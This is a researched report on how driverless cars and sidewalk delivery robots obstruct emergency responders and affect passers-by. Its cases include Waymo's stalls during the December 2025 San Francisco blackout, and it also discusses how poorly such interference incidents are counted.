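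Crews improvised, with mixed results. Wheel chocks had worked on Sacramento Street, but on June 28 a Waymo drove over the one under its tire, made a U-turn and left. On May 31 an officer moved the device mounted where a Cruise car's side mirror would be, a technique firefighters had learned from instructions. The car paused, and its screens showed that it had "reported a collision". Then it moved slowly to within 18 inches of the fire engine's bumper and parked beside the engine for several minutes with its doors locked.

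On April 29, 2023, a fire crew woke a passenger in a Waymo that was blocking a narrow street. After the passenger left, a firefighter got into the driver's seat to move the car, but a Waymo representative refused permission and said a technician had to come. One of the officers who reviewed the report called this very concerning.

### Austin, March 2026

By 2026, police in Austin could move a driverless car themselves. In the early hours of March 1, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 at Buford's, a bar on West 6th Street. A Waymo was blocking the street as paramedics approached, and the ambulance driver had to look for another way in. Within a minute and a half of arriving, a police officer got into the car and drove it into a nearby parking garage. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas transportation safety group, told The Texas Tribune that officers had no system for doing this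 four years earlier.

Captain Christa Stedman of Austin-Travis County Emergency Medical Services said her colleagues had resolved the problem "without a significant impact to patient care or overall response operations". City officials said the responders had followed established protocol. Stedman's statement deserves considerable weight because the ambulance service knew when its crews had reached the victims and had no obvious reason to protect Waymo. But the service was describing its own performance, and "significant" does not rule out some delay.

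The video that made the car notorious fits her account. It shows that an ambulance had to turn away, but also that the street was clear again within two minutes. The good outcome depended on an officer who knew what to do and was free to do it, and on another route being available. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the Austin school district's police, said the last thing he would want during an emergency at a school was an autonomous vehicle in the way.

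Tandon and colleagues classify the Austin case as a failure of perception and planning. They recommend that cars learn to keep a corridor open for emergency vehicles and that responders get a direct way to communicate with the cars. The classification is plausible but uncertain, because they worked from public accounts rather than the car's logs. Many of the other incidents on their list also fall under two stages. Their taxonomy is more useful for showing that better sensors alone would not be enough, since a car could identify an ambulance perfectly and still plan to stop in front of it.

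### Safe for whom?

Koopman and Widen argue that the problem starts with how engineers define safety. ISO 26262, a main safety standard for road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm, and harm means physical injury to people. The standard covers hazards caused by vehicle malfunctions. A robotaxi that stops as designed in front of a fire station has not malfunctioned or hit anyone, so its designers could meet the standard without ever considering the person waiting for the fire engine.

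UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous vehicles, already counts damage to property and the environment as a loss. Koopman and Widen would count any "adverse outcome", including harm that a vehicle shifts onto the rest of society. Risk would then combine the probability of a loss, or a pattern of losses, with how much it matters to the people affected. Delaying an ambulance to avoid a small chance of a collision might no longer count as the safe choice for a car.

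Even so, one could add up the risks to everyone and have the car stop whenever stopping would prevent more expected harm from collisions than it would cause through delay. In practice, though, the car has little information about how much harm a delay would cause. A fire engine behind it shows the same lights whether it is going to a false alarm or a burning apartment building.

Koopman and Widen also doubt that reducing total risk is enough. They imagine an automated system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, and they expect that many people would reject it. They therefore want designers to satisfy fixed constraints as well. For example, a car might have to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire truck with its lights on is near, regardless of the collision risk its software estimates. It might also have to avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck.

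One argument against rigid rules of this kind draws on one of the worst robotaxi crashes so far. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but struck them too. Tandon and colleagues cite this as a case where a sudden stop made things worse. In Koopman and Widen's account, though, the car caused further injury by moving out of the lane. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging them underneath. A rule about clearing the way therefore needs some assurance that the car can detect what is around and underneath it.

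The proposed definitions may also be too broad. Koopman and Widen's examples of safety problems include robotaxis drawing passengers away from mass transit, which is safer per mile. Under such a broad definition, a company could not call its cars safe without accounting for their effect on the bus system's finances. Koopman and Widen concede that designers cannot assess every such effect in advance. But a narrower definition could still count blocked ambulances as a safety problem. The effect is direct and cities have reported it for years, so designers can hardly claim it was unforeseeable.

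### The night the signals went dark

Koopman and Widen asked in 2024 what would happen to driverless fleets if a disaster cut communications or power to traffic signals. San Francisco got part of the answer on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Videos described by Fortune (2025) showed some Waymos stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking and others stopped in the middle of intersections. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood later spoke of fire trucks and buses stuck behind "helpless Waymos" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

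Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. Some of those stops were caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark signals. The most widely repeated figure for that night, more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, is therefore misleading. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), both used it.

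Less is known about how long the cars stood still. The commission defined a stoppage as lasting at least two minutes, and over 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff, tow trucks or responders had to retrieve the rest, about 62 cars, including some that had parked out of the way. The commission asked Waymo how long the stoppages lasted, but Waymo gave no durations in its reply. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives again declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

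Waymo has explained the cause more fully. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. The company adopted this precaution when its fleet was smaller. That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and for the first few hours they had little trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests began to arrive much faster than usual, agents fell behind, and cars waiting at intersections for answers added to the congestion.

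If one in ten of the 829 cars had requested help at the same moment, there would have been 83 requests from San Francisco alone, more than the 70 or so agents Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. Remote assistance works with so few people because cars in different places usually need help at different times, but a blackout causes many of them to need it at once.

Lost cell service may also have contributed to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which the cars need to contact an agent. In its account to the state, Waymo attributed the delays to the backlog and did not mention lost connections.

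The company had begun returning cars to its depot at about 3 p.m. because of power outages at its own facilities. At about 5:55 p.m. it suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park or recall cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned a Waymo chief executive that day to ask that the cars be removed. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) raised the possibility in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* that this call prompted the company's decision. Koopman told Police1, a news site for police officers, that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the problem an "operational management failure". That would put the main fault outside the stages of perception, planning and control, in the company's lack of a plan for hundreds of cars that may each have been reasonably cautious.

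The surge in requests also slowed the hotline Waymo runs for first responders, according to the company. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Crews were therefore most likely to have trouble getting through on the night they had the most stalled cars to deal with.

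SFCTA reported that at least three Waymos hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo's representative was less specific, conceding a "small number of instances" of obstruction in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In a later filing, the company mentioned two cars that responders had moved by hand. Gridlock across the city may explain some of the 40-minute delay, but it is still far longer than any in the 2023 cases above.

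Waymo apologized at the March hearing and took responsibility for the communication failures. It has since given its cars more information about outages, so they send fewer requests at dark traffic signals. It can now mark a whole area as blacked out, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals sets off an internal alert. The company also said it had given hotline staff more training and improved its staffing for major incidents, but it would not tell the supervisors how many people it had added.

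These changes probably make another blackout less disruptive, but they help less with disruption from other causes, such as an earthquake that damages both roads and phone networks, or traffic like that after the July 4 fireworks in 2026. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that regulators should set rules for how companies use remote assistance. Waymo told the state commission that the blackout had raised no safety issue that the commission's rulemaking needed to address.

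### What companies provide, and what still fails

Operators give emergency services response guides, hotlines and training. By early 2023 Cruise had made a 19-minute video with San Francisco's police and firefighters. It repeatedly included instructions to call a phone number and ended by showing how to saw through a disabled car without getting an electric shock. In December 2025 Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had trained more than 25,000 first responders in the United States and abroad. It also publishes a guide for police officers.

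The training seems to have helped in Austin, but coverage is uneven. By March 2026, San Antonio's police and firefighters had received instruction and a quick-reference guide on how to contact the company and redirect a car away from a scene. Dallas was still working out its protocols, although Waymo had started operating there the week before the Austin shooting. Even with 25,000 people trained, an officer who encounters a stopped car may not be one of them.

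Training doesn't help much if responders can't reach the company. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, told the March hearing that firefighters cannot always reach Waymo and that its remote staff sometimes cannot move the car. Responders then have to move it themselves. Carroll said this was turning them into "default roadside assistance", and Waymo's representatives agreed that the city's crews were moving too many cars. A 2024 California law required companies to connect responders to a person within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026.

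Police officials who spoke to PERF also still complain about how the cars respond to hand signals, despite the progress TÜV SÜD found. Software updates may fix this over time, but they can take several attempts. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 after Austin's school district complained about cars passing its buses, and issued a recall that December. The case in which a remote agent wrongly cleared a car to pass came the following month.

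Driverless cars wouldn't need to read hand signals at emergency scenes if they stayed away from them. In June 2023, after two Cruise cars met head-on beside parked fire trucks and froze, a San Francisco fire officer suggested programming the cars to go around the block, as most drivers do. At the March 2026 hearing, the city's fire and emergency management departments similarly asked Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" alerts. The company's representative said he could not commit to it that day.

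## How do passers-by and other road users shape what the machines do?

Fire crews have a hotline to call and, in some cities, training in how to move a stuck car. A pedestrian who meets a robot on the sidewalk usually has neither and did not plan to deal with it. *The Forgotten in HRI* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten et al., 2020) calls such people "incidentally copresent persons". HRI stands for human-robot interaction, a field that had until then worked mostly in laboratories.

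Much research on robot users asks whether they will adopt a robot, often using the technology acceptance model, which predicts adoption from how useful and easy to use people expect a product to be. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) argues that this approach fits chance encounters badly, because passers-by have no prior intention to use the robot. Declining to adopt a robot also doesn't stop it from coming towards them. Many studies of chance encounters therefore record what people do, such as stepping aside, helping or standing in the way.

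Encounters with passers-by far outnumber the ones companies plan for. For *Inconsequential Encounters*, Dobrosovestnova (2025) interviewed three employees of Starship, which runs small delivery robots in several countries. One estimated informally that customers account for about 1 percent of people's interactions with the robots.

### Making way

Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti followed Starship's robots through the English towns of Milton Keynes and Northampton for *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (2024). The six-wheeled robots stand about knee-high and weigh around 35 kilograms. The researchers filmed about 12 hours of video and compared it with a week of observations in Tallinn, Estonia.

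Most people paid the robots little attention but still adjusted to them. Two pedestrians walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamppost. A restaurant worker taking in a delivery pulled his trolley out of the way three times in about ten seconds, and waited for the robot to pass before placing a traffic cone. Another robot braked hard for no visible reason, and the person walking behind it almost fell.

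Pelikan and colleagues call this effort "accommodation work" and warn that it does not imply acceptance. A company that counts completed deliveries would credit its software for them, although strangers did part of the work. Twelve hours of video can't show how often this happens, but the later video study *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes it as a recurring observation in the field.

Drivers adjust to one another too. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, Brown (2024) explains that they use movement to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. A car that stops abruptly whenever its software has a problem disrupts this exchange, since the driver opposite may take the stop as an offer to go first. Brown and two colleagues had analyzed 18 hours of footage of self-driving cars from 70 YouTube videos (University of Copenhagen, 2023). People probably post the strangest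 moments on YouTube, so the footage is better for studying how misunderstandings unfold than for estimating how common they are.

Some developers have asked the public to adapt. Borenstein and colleagues quote the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, whose advice to pedestrians was "Please be lawful and please be considerate." The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that self-driving cars were supposed to eliminate traffic deaths, but now seemed to need everyone else to change their behavior for that to happen.

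### Helping and testing

People in Tallinn also helped the robots. Dobrosovestnova saw five instances during four days of observation there in December 2021 (*With a Little Help of Humans*, Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss, 2022). In three of them, a passer-by freed a robot from snow by clearing a path with a foot or gently pushing the robot. Another person moved an electric scooter out of a robot's way, and another pressed the button at a pedestrian crossing.

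People who discussed the robots online disagreed about whether to help stuck ones. One thought helping was a moral duty, another called it "crowd-sourced free labor", and a third thought people should leave the robots alone because developers need to see failures to fix them. Dobrosovestnova argues that the help is partly work, since it contributes a little to a company's income, and partly care for the robot or for other people in the community. A company can profit from the help even when the helper acts out of care.

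For *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023), Weinberg and colleagues spent 25 hours observing delivery robots in a pilot that the city of Pittsburgh ran with the startup Kiwibot in 2021, and interviewed eight pedestrians. They saw a woman spend about a minute examining a robot whose front wheel had dropped into the edge of the road. She lifted it out, patted it and walked on smiling. The robot almost certainly had no customer waiting, because the pilot made 1,400 simulated deliveries and only nine real ones, but passers-by had no way to tell which were real.

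Children tested the robots. Two boys pushed and pulled one about two feet along the sidewalk, then ran over to another, which stopped as they approached. They asked whether it could hear them and stood in front of it until an employee came over. A mother and four children surrounded another robot for more than a minute, leaving less room for other pedestrians. Neither group seemed to mean any harm.

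Starship's employees told Dobrosovestnova that they had not expected strangers to help the robots. Once they saw people helping, the company gave its remote staff a way to make a robot ask for help aloud. The company still tries not to depend on this help, and would rather send a robot on a route five minutes longer than count on someone to press a button at a crossing. Help can also backfire. A robot may lose track of its position when someone lifts it, and when a driver stops to let a robot cross, both may end up waiting.

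*Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025) suggests that bystanders could help robots resolve uncertainty. It cites a delivery robot that drove under police tape and through an active crime scene, where a person nearby could perhaps have told it to stay out. But a robot that took such advice from anyone would be easy to mislead.

### The crosswalk game

The boys in Pittsburgh quickly found that they could stop a robot by standing in front of it. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) uses game theory to examine what happens when pedestrians know they can stop autonomous cars the same way. He treats a crosswalk without a signal as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but both lose badly if neither gives way.

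The figures in the table are invented to show how the game works. They are losses in seconds, and a crash counts as a very large number of seconds, so lower is better.

| Invented losses, in seconds | The car stops | The car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian 0, car 10 | Pedestrian 1,000,000, car 100,000 |
| The pedestrian waits | Pedestrian 10, car 10 | Pedestrian 10, car 0 |

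Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Either the pedestrian steps out and the car stops, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. Which one they reach depends on what each predicts the other will do.

Suppose the pedestrian thinks there is a probability q that the car will keep going. Stepping out then costs an average of 1,000,000q seconds, while waiting always costs 10. Stepping out is the better choice when

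$$1{,}000{,}000\,q < 10, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

With a human driver, the pedestrian might put q at 1 in 1,000, because a few drivers are drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. Stepping out would lose the pedestrian 1,000 seconds on average, so they wait, and the driver does best to keep going. Careful drivers therefore benefit from the existence of dangerous ones, because pedestrians can't tell them apart.

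With a driverless car, the pedestrian might put the chance of being hit at 1 in a million. The risk of stepping out is then equivalent to losing one second on average, while waiting still takes 10 seconds, so the pedestrian steps out and the car loses 10 seconds. If 30 people do this during one trip, the passenger arrives five minutes late.

In Millard-Ball's model, the pedestrian yields to a human driver but crosses in front of a self-driving car, knowing that it "will not be drunk or distracted", as he put it in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*. He thinks this could slow the cars in cities and hold back their adoption. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he describes two ways planners could respond. They could keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, fencing off the roadway and penalizing jaywalkers, or they could give pedestrians more of the street and keep drop-offs at the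 edge of busy districts.

The model leaves out some reasons pedestrians wait. No car can stop instantly, so stepping out a few feet in front of one is dangerous however cautious its software is. Many people also wait out of habit or courtesy, and might do so even for an empty car.

### Do people take advantage?

Surveys give the prediction some support. In an Australian online survey of 493 people, summarized in *Wait or cross?* (2026), respondents reported a stronger intention to make risky crossings in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers, and thought such crossings less risky. In a Chinese survey of 589 people, those who trusted automated vehicles more were more willing to cross. But respondents were in no danger when they answered, so they may act differently in traffic.

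*Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023) tested a situation closer to the game. In one condition, a yellow signal meant that the car had detected the pedestrians and would stop if they entered its path. Pedestrians stepped into the road at once. When the researchers added groups of cars with a blue signal, which meant the cars would not stop, pedestrians waited longer both at the curb and in the middle of the road. This is close to what the model predicts, since the signals changed what pedestrians could expect from the cars.

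Without such a promise, people seem to be more careful. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), participants pressed a button when they would start to cross in front of an approaching vehicle. When the vehicle yielded, more than 90 percent crossed in front of it only once it had stopped or nearly stopped. Only 118 of 3,000 trials involved a button press while the vehicle was still far away and had not shown whether it would yield. In *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020), a Korean study using virtual cars, some participants took more risks, such as crossing without looking at the car, while others grew more cautious because they could see no driver.

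Simulated crossings can also teach people to be bold. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) warns that participants might step out immediately because they expect the car always to stop. A count of how often pedestrians exploit robotaxis on real streets would be much better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one.

Real robotaxis don't always yield, either. In 2024 a Washington Post columnist, Geoffrey Fowler, tried to cross at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco, taking one step off the curb and then pausing. He recorded more than a dozen Waymos that failed to stop for him, according to *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024). Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, including forward motion, as Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In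 Crosswalks?* reports. Fowler countered that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk. His test shows that a car can be built to avoid hitting people without yielding to everyone who hesitates.

Waymo has since made its cars less deferential. Its product director, Chris Ludwick, said the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). One man described a Waymo that began accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it in a crosswalk. Ludwick cited San Francisco's busy streets and the disruption that overly passive cars cause. He did not mention pedestrians taking advantage of the cars, so the change doesn't confirm the crosswalk game. It does show road users collectively shaping the software, since the company adjusted its cars to how people already behaved on those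 streets.

### Cones, kicks and fires

A pedestrian who steps in front of an autonomous car delays it for a few seconds. Activists from Safe Street Rebel stopped cars for longer with traffic cones. The tactic spread in the summer of 2023, while California was deciding whether to let Cruise and Waymo expand in San Francisco. It let people with no authority over the cars stop them, but only one at a time and only until someone removed the cone. The state approved the expansion that August anyway.

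People were attacking robots before that campaign. During the Pittsburgh pilot in 2021, the city and Kiwibot recorded 17 incidents involving outsiders. Seven people kicked a robot, and three flipped one over or threw it into a dumpster. Another three incidents were vandalism, including graffiti and a traffic cone placed on a robot. These numbers are small for a six-month pilot, but it never had more than three robots running at once.

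Attacks on robotaxis have been more destructive. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to an empty Waymo during Lunar New Year celebrations. In June 2025 people burned several Waymos in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids, and the company temporarily suspended its service downtown.

Such acts can be read as protest. Pelikan and colleagues link the direct action in San Francisco to people whose work in accommodating the cars was overlooked by designers. On this reading, people who have to make room for the cars every day, and whom nobody consulted, refuse in the only way they can. This fits the coning campaign well, since the activists publicly explained their objections.

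Others treat interference as a crime, or at least as abuse. Waymo called the coning vandalism and said it would report incidents to the police. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an opinion piece, argues that someone who obstructs a robotaxi mainly hurts other people, such as a nurse on the way to a shift. It recommends social disapproval, backed by loud alarms or a remote operator telling the person to step away. Interference does harm passengers, and a burning car endangers everyone near it. But the article's main example of a pedestrian exploiting a robotaxi is imagined, so it is weak evidence that such behavior is common.

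The act alone often doesn't show what a person meant by it. In one of the English videos, a window cleaner gives a robot a little kick. Someone logging incidents might record this as abuse, but the video shows that he had stopped work and stepped aside for the robot, which then slowed down in the gap he had made. Starship's employees likewise suspect that some people who break the flags on their robots are only curious. Setting fire to a car is a crime whatever the motive, but it can also be a protest. In the Chinatown case, we can't tell much from the fire alone about what the crowd thought of driverless cars.

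### How street behavior reaches the company

Starship's employees described how people's behavior on the street led the company to change its robots. When people were harassing a robot, remote staff could sound a siren. The company reviewed videos of these incidents, found that the siren seemed to work, and programmed the robots to sound it automatically. It also planned a cheaper flag and wrote software to detect when someone had broken one. Previously, staff might learn of a broken flag only when the robot came back in the evening.

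The people in those videos had no say in what the company learned from them. Someone who blocks a robot because they think it doesn't belong on the sidewalk may help the company build a better siren. The same could happen with any recording that developers use to train or test driving software. A car trained on footage of people making way might drive as if others will too, even if the people in the footage resented having to move.

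Influence also depends on whether a company can measure it. One Starship employee said he could put half a million into voice interaction with passers-by but had no way of knowing what effect it would have. Projects with a clear saving, such as launching in a new place, usually took priority. Ideas that took little work had a better chance, and one employee said that some of the most popular features, such as a robot saying thank you, had been close to weekend projects.

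Organized groups get more attention. The employees said that people with disabilities had been much more vocal as a group, and the company was working with them on how its robots should behave. Someone in a wheelchair often can't leave the sidewalk to let a robot pass. The company also considered how a robot might cause an elderly person to fall, but the employees said they had thought this through themselves. Most other passers-by have no relationship with the company and no regular way to tell it what they think.

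Pittsburgh tried harder than most cities to inform passers-by about the robots. It held ten public events, and residents could report problems by calling 311 or 911. Even so, Weinberg and colleagues kept meeting people who didn't know what the robots were for. Two painters guessed that the robots carried mail and were filming everyone. A group of construction workers asked one another who was controlling the robot and how many there were, and nobody could answer. Each robot had a QR code on top that linked to the city's explanation, but pedestrians had to lean over a stationary robot to scan it, and the researchers never saw anyone do so.

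## How large is the burden on emergency workers, and how well is it measured?

Passers-by rarely record having to make way for a robot, but emergency workers often do because writing reports is part of their job. Their reports are the main public evidence of interference incidents, in which a vehicle obstructs or distracts emergency, transit or road workers, whether or not it hits anything. The reports leave little doubt that the problem is real, but they are poor evidence of its size.

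### The first counts

Mission Local (2023) counted 55 of the San Francisco Fire Department's "Unusual Occurrence" reports on driverless cars by August 8, 2023, most of them written since May. The department renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" in June. The department's count later reached 74.

In *CPUC Status Conference*, a set of slides for the California Public Utilities Commission, city officials Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) counted almost 600 reported incidents since driverless operations began, which they called "likely a fraction of actual incidents". This total is much larger than the number of fire reports, but it covers unexpected stops anywhere in San Francisco, while the fire reports cover only encounters with fire crews. In Austin, city staff logged 52 incidents from July to October 2023.

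### Newer counts

In July 2026 Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department told ABC7 San Francisco that the department had 31 internal documents about autonomous vehicles. The station did not give the period they cover, but they can't be every report since 2022, because the department already had 55 by August 2023. They may come only from recent months, or the department may now keep its records differently. Either way, comparing 31 with 55 or 74 doesn't show whether the cars have improved.

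San Francisco's street and transit agency has a broader count. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight on December 20, 2025, the day of the blackout, and six on the previous Saturday, which the agency considered more typical. At six a day, the city would receive about 180 reports a month. One Saturday is too little data for a reliable average, but it suggests that the fire department's documents cover a small part of the reports the city receives.

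Austin's log had grown to 230 incidents by March 2026, averaging 13 a month in the first four months and about six a month afterwards. The drop may not reflect progress, because Cruise stopped driving there in October 2023 and the later average probably includes many months with few driverless cars on the streets.

Journalists have done much of the counting nationwide. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that CNN reviewed police reports, city complaints, lawsuits and videos and found hundreds of incidents involving Waymo cars. These included cars that blocked emergency crews, drove into construction zones or failed to yield to pedestrians. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reports that TechCrunch counted only cases in which responders had to take control of a Waymo during an emergency, and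 found at least six through March 2026.

The figure of six is almost certainly too low. SFMTA's records include at least four incidents from the blackout alone in which responders moved stuck cars, although some of those cars may have been blocking ordinary traffic or transit. Waymo mentioned two in its filing about that night.

The federal regulator, NHTSA, has not published a count that would show how large the burden is. In July 2026 it described a "clear pattern" of interference and "multiple instances", but gave no total in its announcement. Axios reported that NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation at that point, although it often does for similar concerns.

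### Who writes a report

In San Francisco, the officer in charge of a crew writes the report and addresses it to the department chief. It then passes through several senior officers, who can add comments. The San Francisco Fire Department file shows that after the first report, in April 2022, an officer noted that city staff would work with Cruise and gather more information. By 2026, according to Elias, a deputy chief was collecting the reports and meeting with the companies about them.

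Whether an incident is reported depends largely on whether the officer thought it was worth writing down. Every report in the file adds one to the count. Some describe engines that a car stopped on the way to a fire, but others describe a car that drove through a hose drill, an engine blocked at what turned out to be a false alarm, and two Cruise cars that blocked a ladder truck returning from a call.

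The discretion that Lipsky found in frontline work therefore also affects the data. One crew may report every car that hesitates in front of it, while another reports only those that delay it by several minutes. In a report dated April 20, 2023, a senior officer called the cars a "daily problem". If crews had reported one incident a day from then until August 8, they would have written about 110 reports, twice as many as the department had written since April 2022. Either the officer was exaggerating or crews did not report most incidents.

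The number of reports is also an imprecise measure of the number of incidents. Two of the reports from April 14, 2023 appear to describe the same car at the same hose drill. An officer marked a report from June 2022 as a duplicate. Another report, about a car that stopped eight feet behind an engine, seems to have stayed a draft and never gone to a superior. A senior officer sent one report back for an edit before passing it on.

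The form is a numbered narrative. Only some officers timed the delay, and they had no standard way to record how it affected the people waiting for help. After a fire on Howard Street in April 2023, the crew could identify the car only as a Cruise vehicle, because it drove off before anyone could photograph it or note its plate.

Writing reports also takes time away from responding to incidents, so crews probably report a smaller share of them when they are busiest. SFMTA wrote that its staff put service ahead of paperwork during the blackout, and that transit controllers verbally described more incidents than its records contain. The fire department took 801 calls in the 24 hours from 8 a.m. that day, compared with a daily average of 507. A busy day can still produce many reports. Mission Local found that the department's one-day record was four, during the windstorm of March 2023.

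SFMTA learned of most of its 42 blackout incidents from the public. Calls to 311, the city's line for complaints and requests, accounted for 32, and calls to 911 for seven. Fire department leaders and transit operators each reported three. These add up to more than 42 because the sources overlap slightly. A log built this way depends on bystanders who know whom to call, so it will tend to miss cars that block empty streets.

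### What companies must report, and what they keep

Crash data are more systematic because federal rules require operators of driverless cars to report crashes to NHTSA. The rules don't require a crash report when a car stops in front of a ladder truck without touching anything.

In September 2023, Bay Area members of Congress Nancy Pelosi and Kevin Mullin asked NHTSA to fill this gap. They wanted data on blocked lanes, interference with emergency crews and how often companies had to retrieve cars (Rep. Kevin Mullin, *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo To Turn Over Safety Data*, 2023). They also asked how the cars coped when traffic signals or cell networks failed, a situation Waymo's fleet would face two years later. Waymo replied that it already went beyond its reporting requirements, and Cruise said it followed them.

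State reporting has also had gaps. Nicholson and colleagues told California's regulators in 2023 that the state collected no data on how often autonomous cars interfered with responders. In 2026 The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, reported that Waymo still did not have to tell the state's motor vehicle department about most incidents involving cars in full driverless mode, though the rules were due to change that year. The site gave the example of KitKat, a well-known shop cat that a Waymo ran over and killed. The public might never have heard about the death if no one had witnessed it. Texas revised its crash form in 2023 so that police can record whether a vehicle was autonomous, but officers fill it in only after a crash. Arizona lawmakers proposed requiring companies to report near misses, but the bill failed.

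The companies have far better information, since they know where their cars are and when they stop. Cruise answered NHTSA's questions about how often it retrieved cars and how quickly it responded, but the public version of its answers was redacted. San Francisco officials included the redacted passages in their slides.

After the 2025 blackout, Waymo disclosed how many stops its cars had made. It gave the state commission further details under a claim of confidentiality, so SFMTA could not see how long each stop had lasted or whether it was near a fire station or a transit line.

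Waymo reasonably argues that evaluating the stops would take expert manual review, but that is also a reason to let people outside the company review them. SFMTA proposed that city staff and the companies review the data together, which would help distinguish cars waiting in ordinary queues from cars that blocked an ambulance.

### How far an estimate can move

Suppose one wants to know how often driverless cars stopped unexpectedly in San Francisco in the period up to August 2023. Let N be the number of incidents in the log, M the miles the cars drove in millions, and r the share of incidents that anyone reported. Then

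$$\text{incidents per million miles} = \frac{N}{r \times M}$$

N is about 600, according to the city's log. Cruise told the commission's August meeting that its cars had driven over 3 million miles (Wyoming Public Media, 2023), and Waymo had cited its first million that year. M is therefore about 4, although both companies had also driven in other cities and Waymo had probably passed its first million by August.

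Nobody measured r in 2023, but data from the blackout give two rough values. The city logged 42 incidents that night. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that at least 63 of the stops ended with someone retrieving the car by hand. The city logged about two-thirds of the real incidents if only those 63 stops count, and about 2.6 percent if all 1,593 stops that Waymo disclosed do.

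| Assumed share reported | Estimated incidents | Per million miles | Miles between incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 600 | 150 | 6,700 |
| Two-thirds | 900 | 225 | 4,400 |
| 2.6 percent | 23,000 | 5,800 | 170 |

The rate in the bottom row is more than 25 times the rate in the row above it, although both use the same log and mileage. An error in the mileage matters little by comparison. If the cars had really driven 8 million miles, every rate would halve.

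Both reporting rates are crude. One logged incident could involve several cars, the city and Waymo counted over slightly different hours, and people behave differently in a blackout. The gap between the two rates comes mostly from disagreement about what counts as an incident, which more diligent reporting would not resolve.

Logs are equally unreliable for trends, because a change in the reporting rate, r, affects them in the same way as a change in how often the cars cause incidents. If crews who once reported two-thirds of incidents grow tired of the form and report one-third, the log falls by half even if the number of incidents stays the same. A new form or a public controversy can increase reporting. Most of San Francisco's 55 fire reports date from months when the companies were expanding, but the state was also about to vote on that expansion, which gave officers a good reason to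 report incidents.

The number of cars on the road also changes. The Verge Today's *Driverless car chaos in SF is on the decline* reported a drop in the fire department's figures by early 2024, and attributed most of it to Cruise taking its cars off the road. More recently, officials in Austin and San Francisco told federal regulators that Waymo's behavior around emergencies had worsened again, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*. Their impression deserves some weight because they deal with the cars regularly, but it could reflect either worse software or a bigger fleet whose cars they meet more often.

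Dividing by trips instead of miles would not solve this. In a filing with California's regulators, Waymo reported more than 450,000 paid trips a week across four states, but that count leaves out the driving that cars do between passengers, when they can also block a fire station.

### Why fewer crashes and more obstruction can both be true

Waymo's crash record is the best-known evidence in the companies' favor and much better evidence than the logs. Waymo (2026) compared more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026 with human driving in the same areas over the same period. Regardless of who was at fault, its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes that caused any reported injury and 94 percent fewer that caused a serious or fatal injury.

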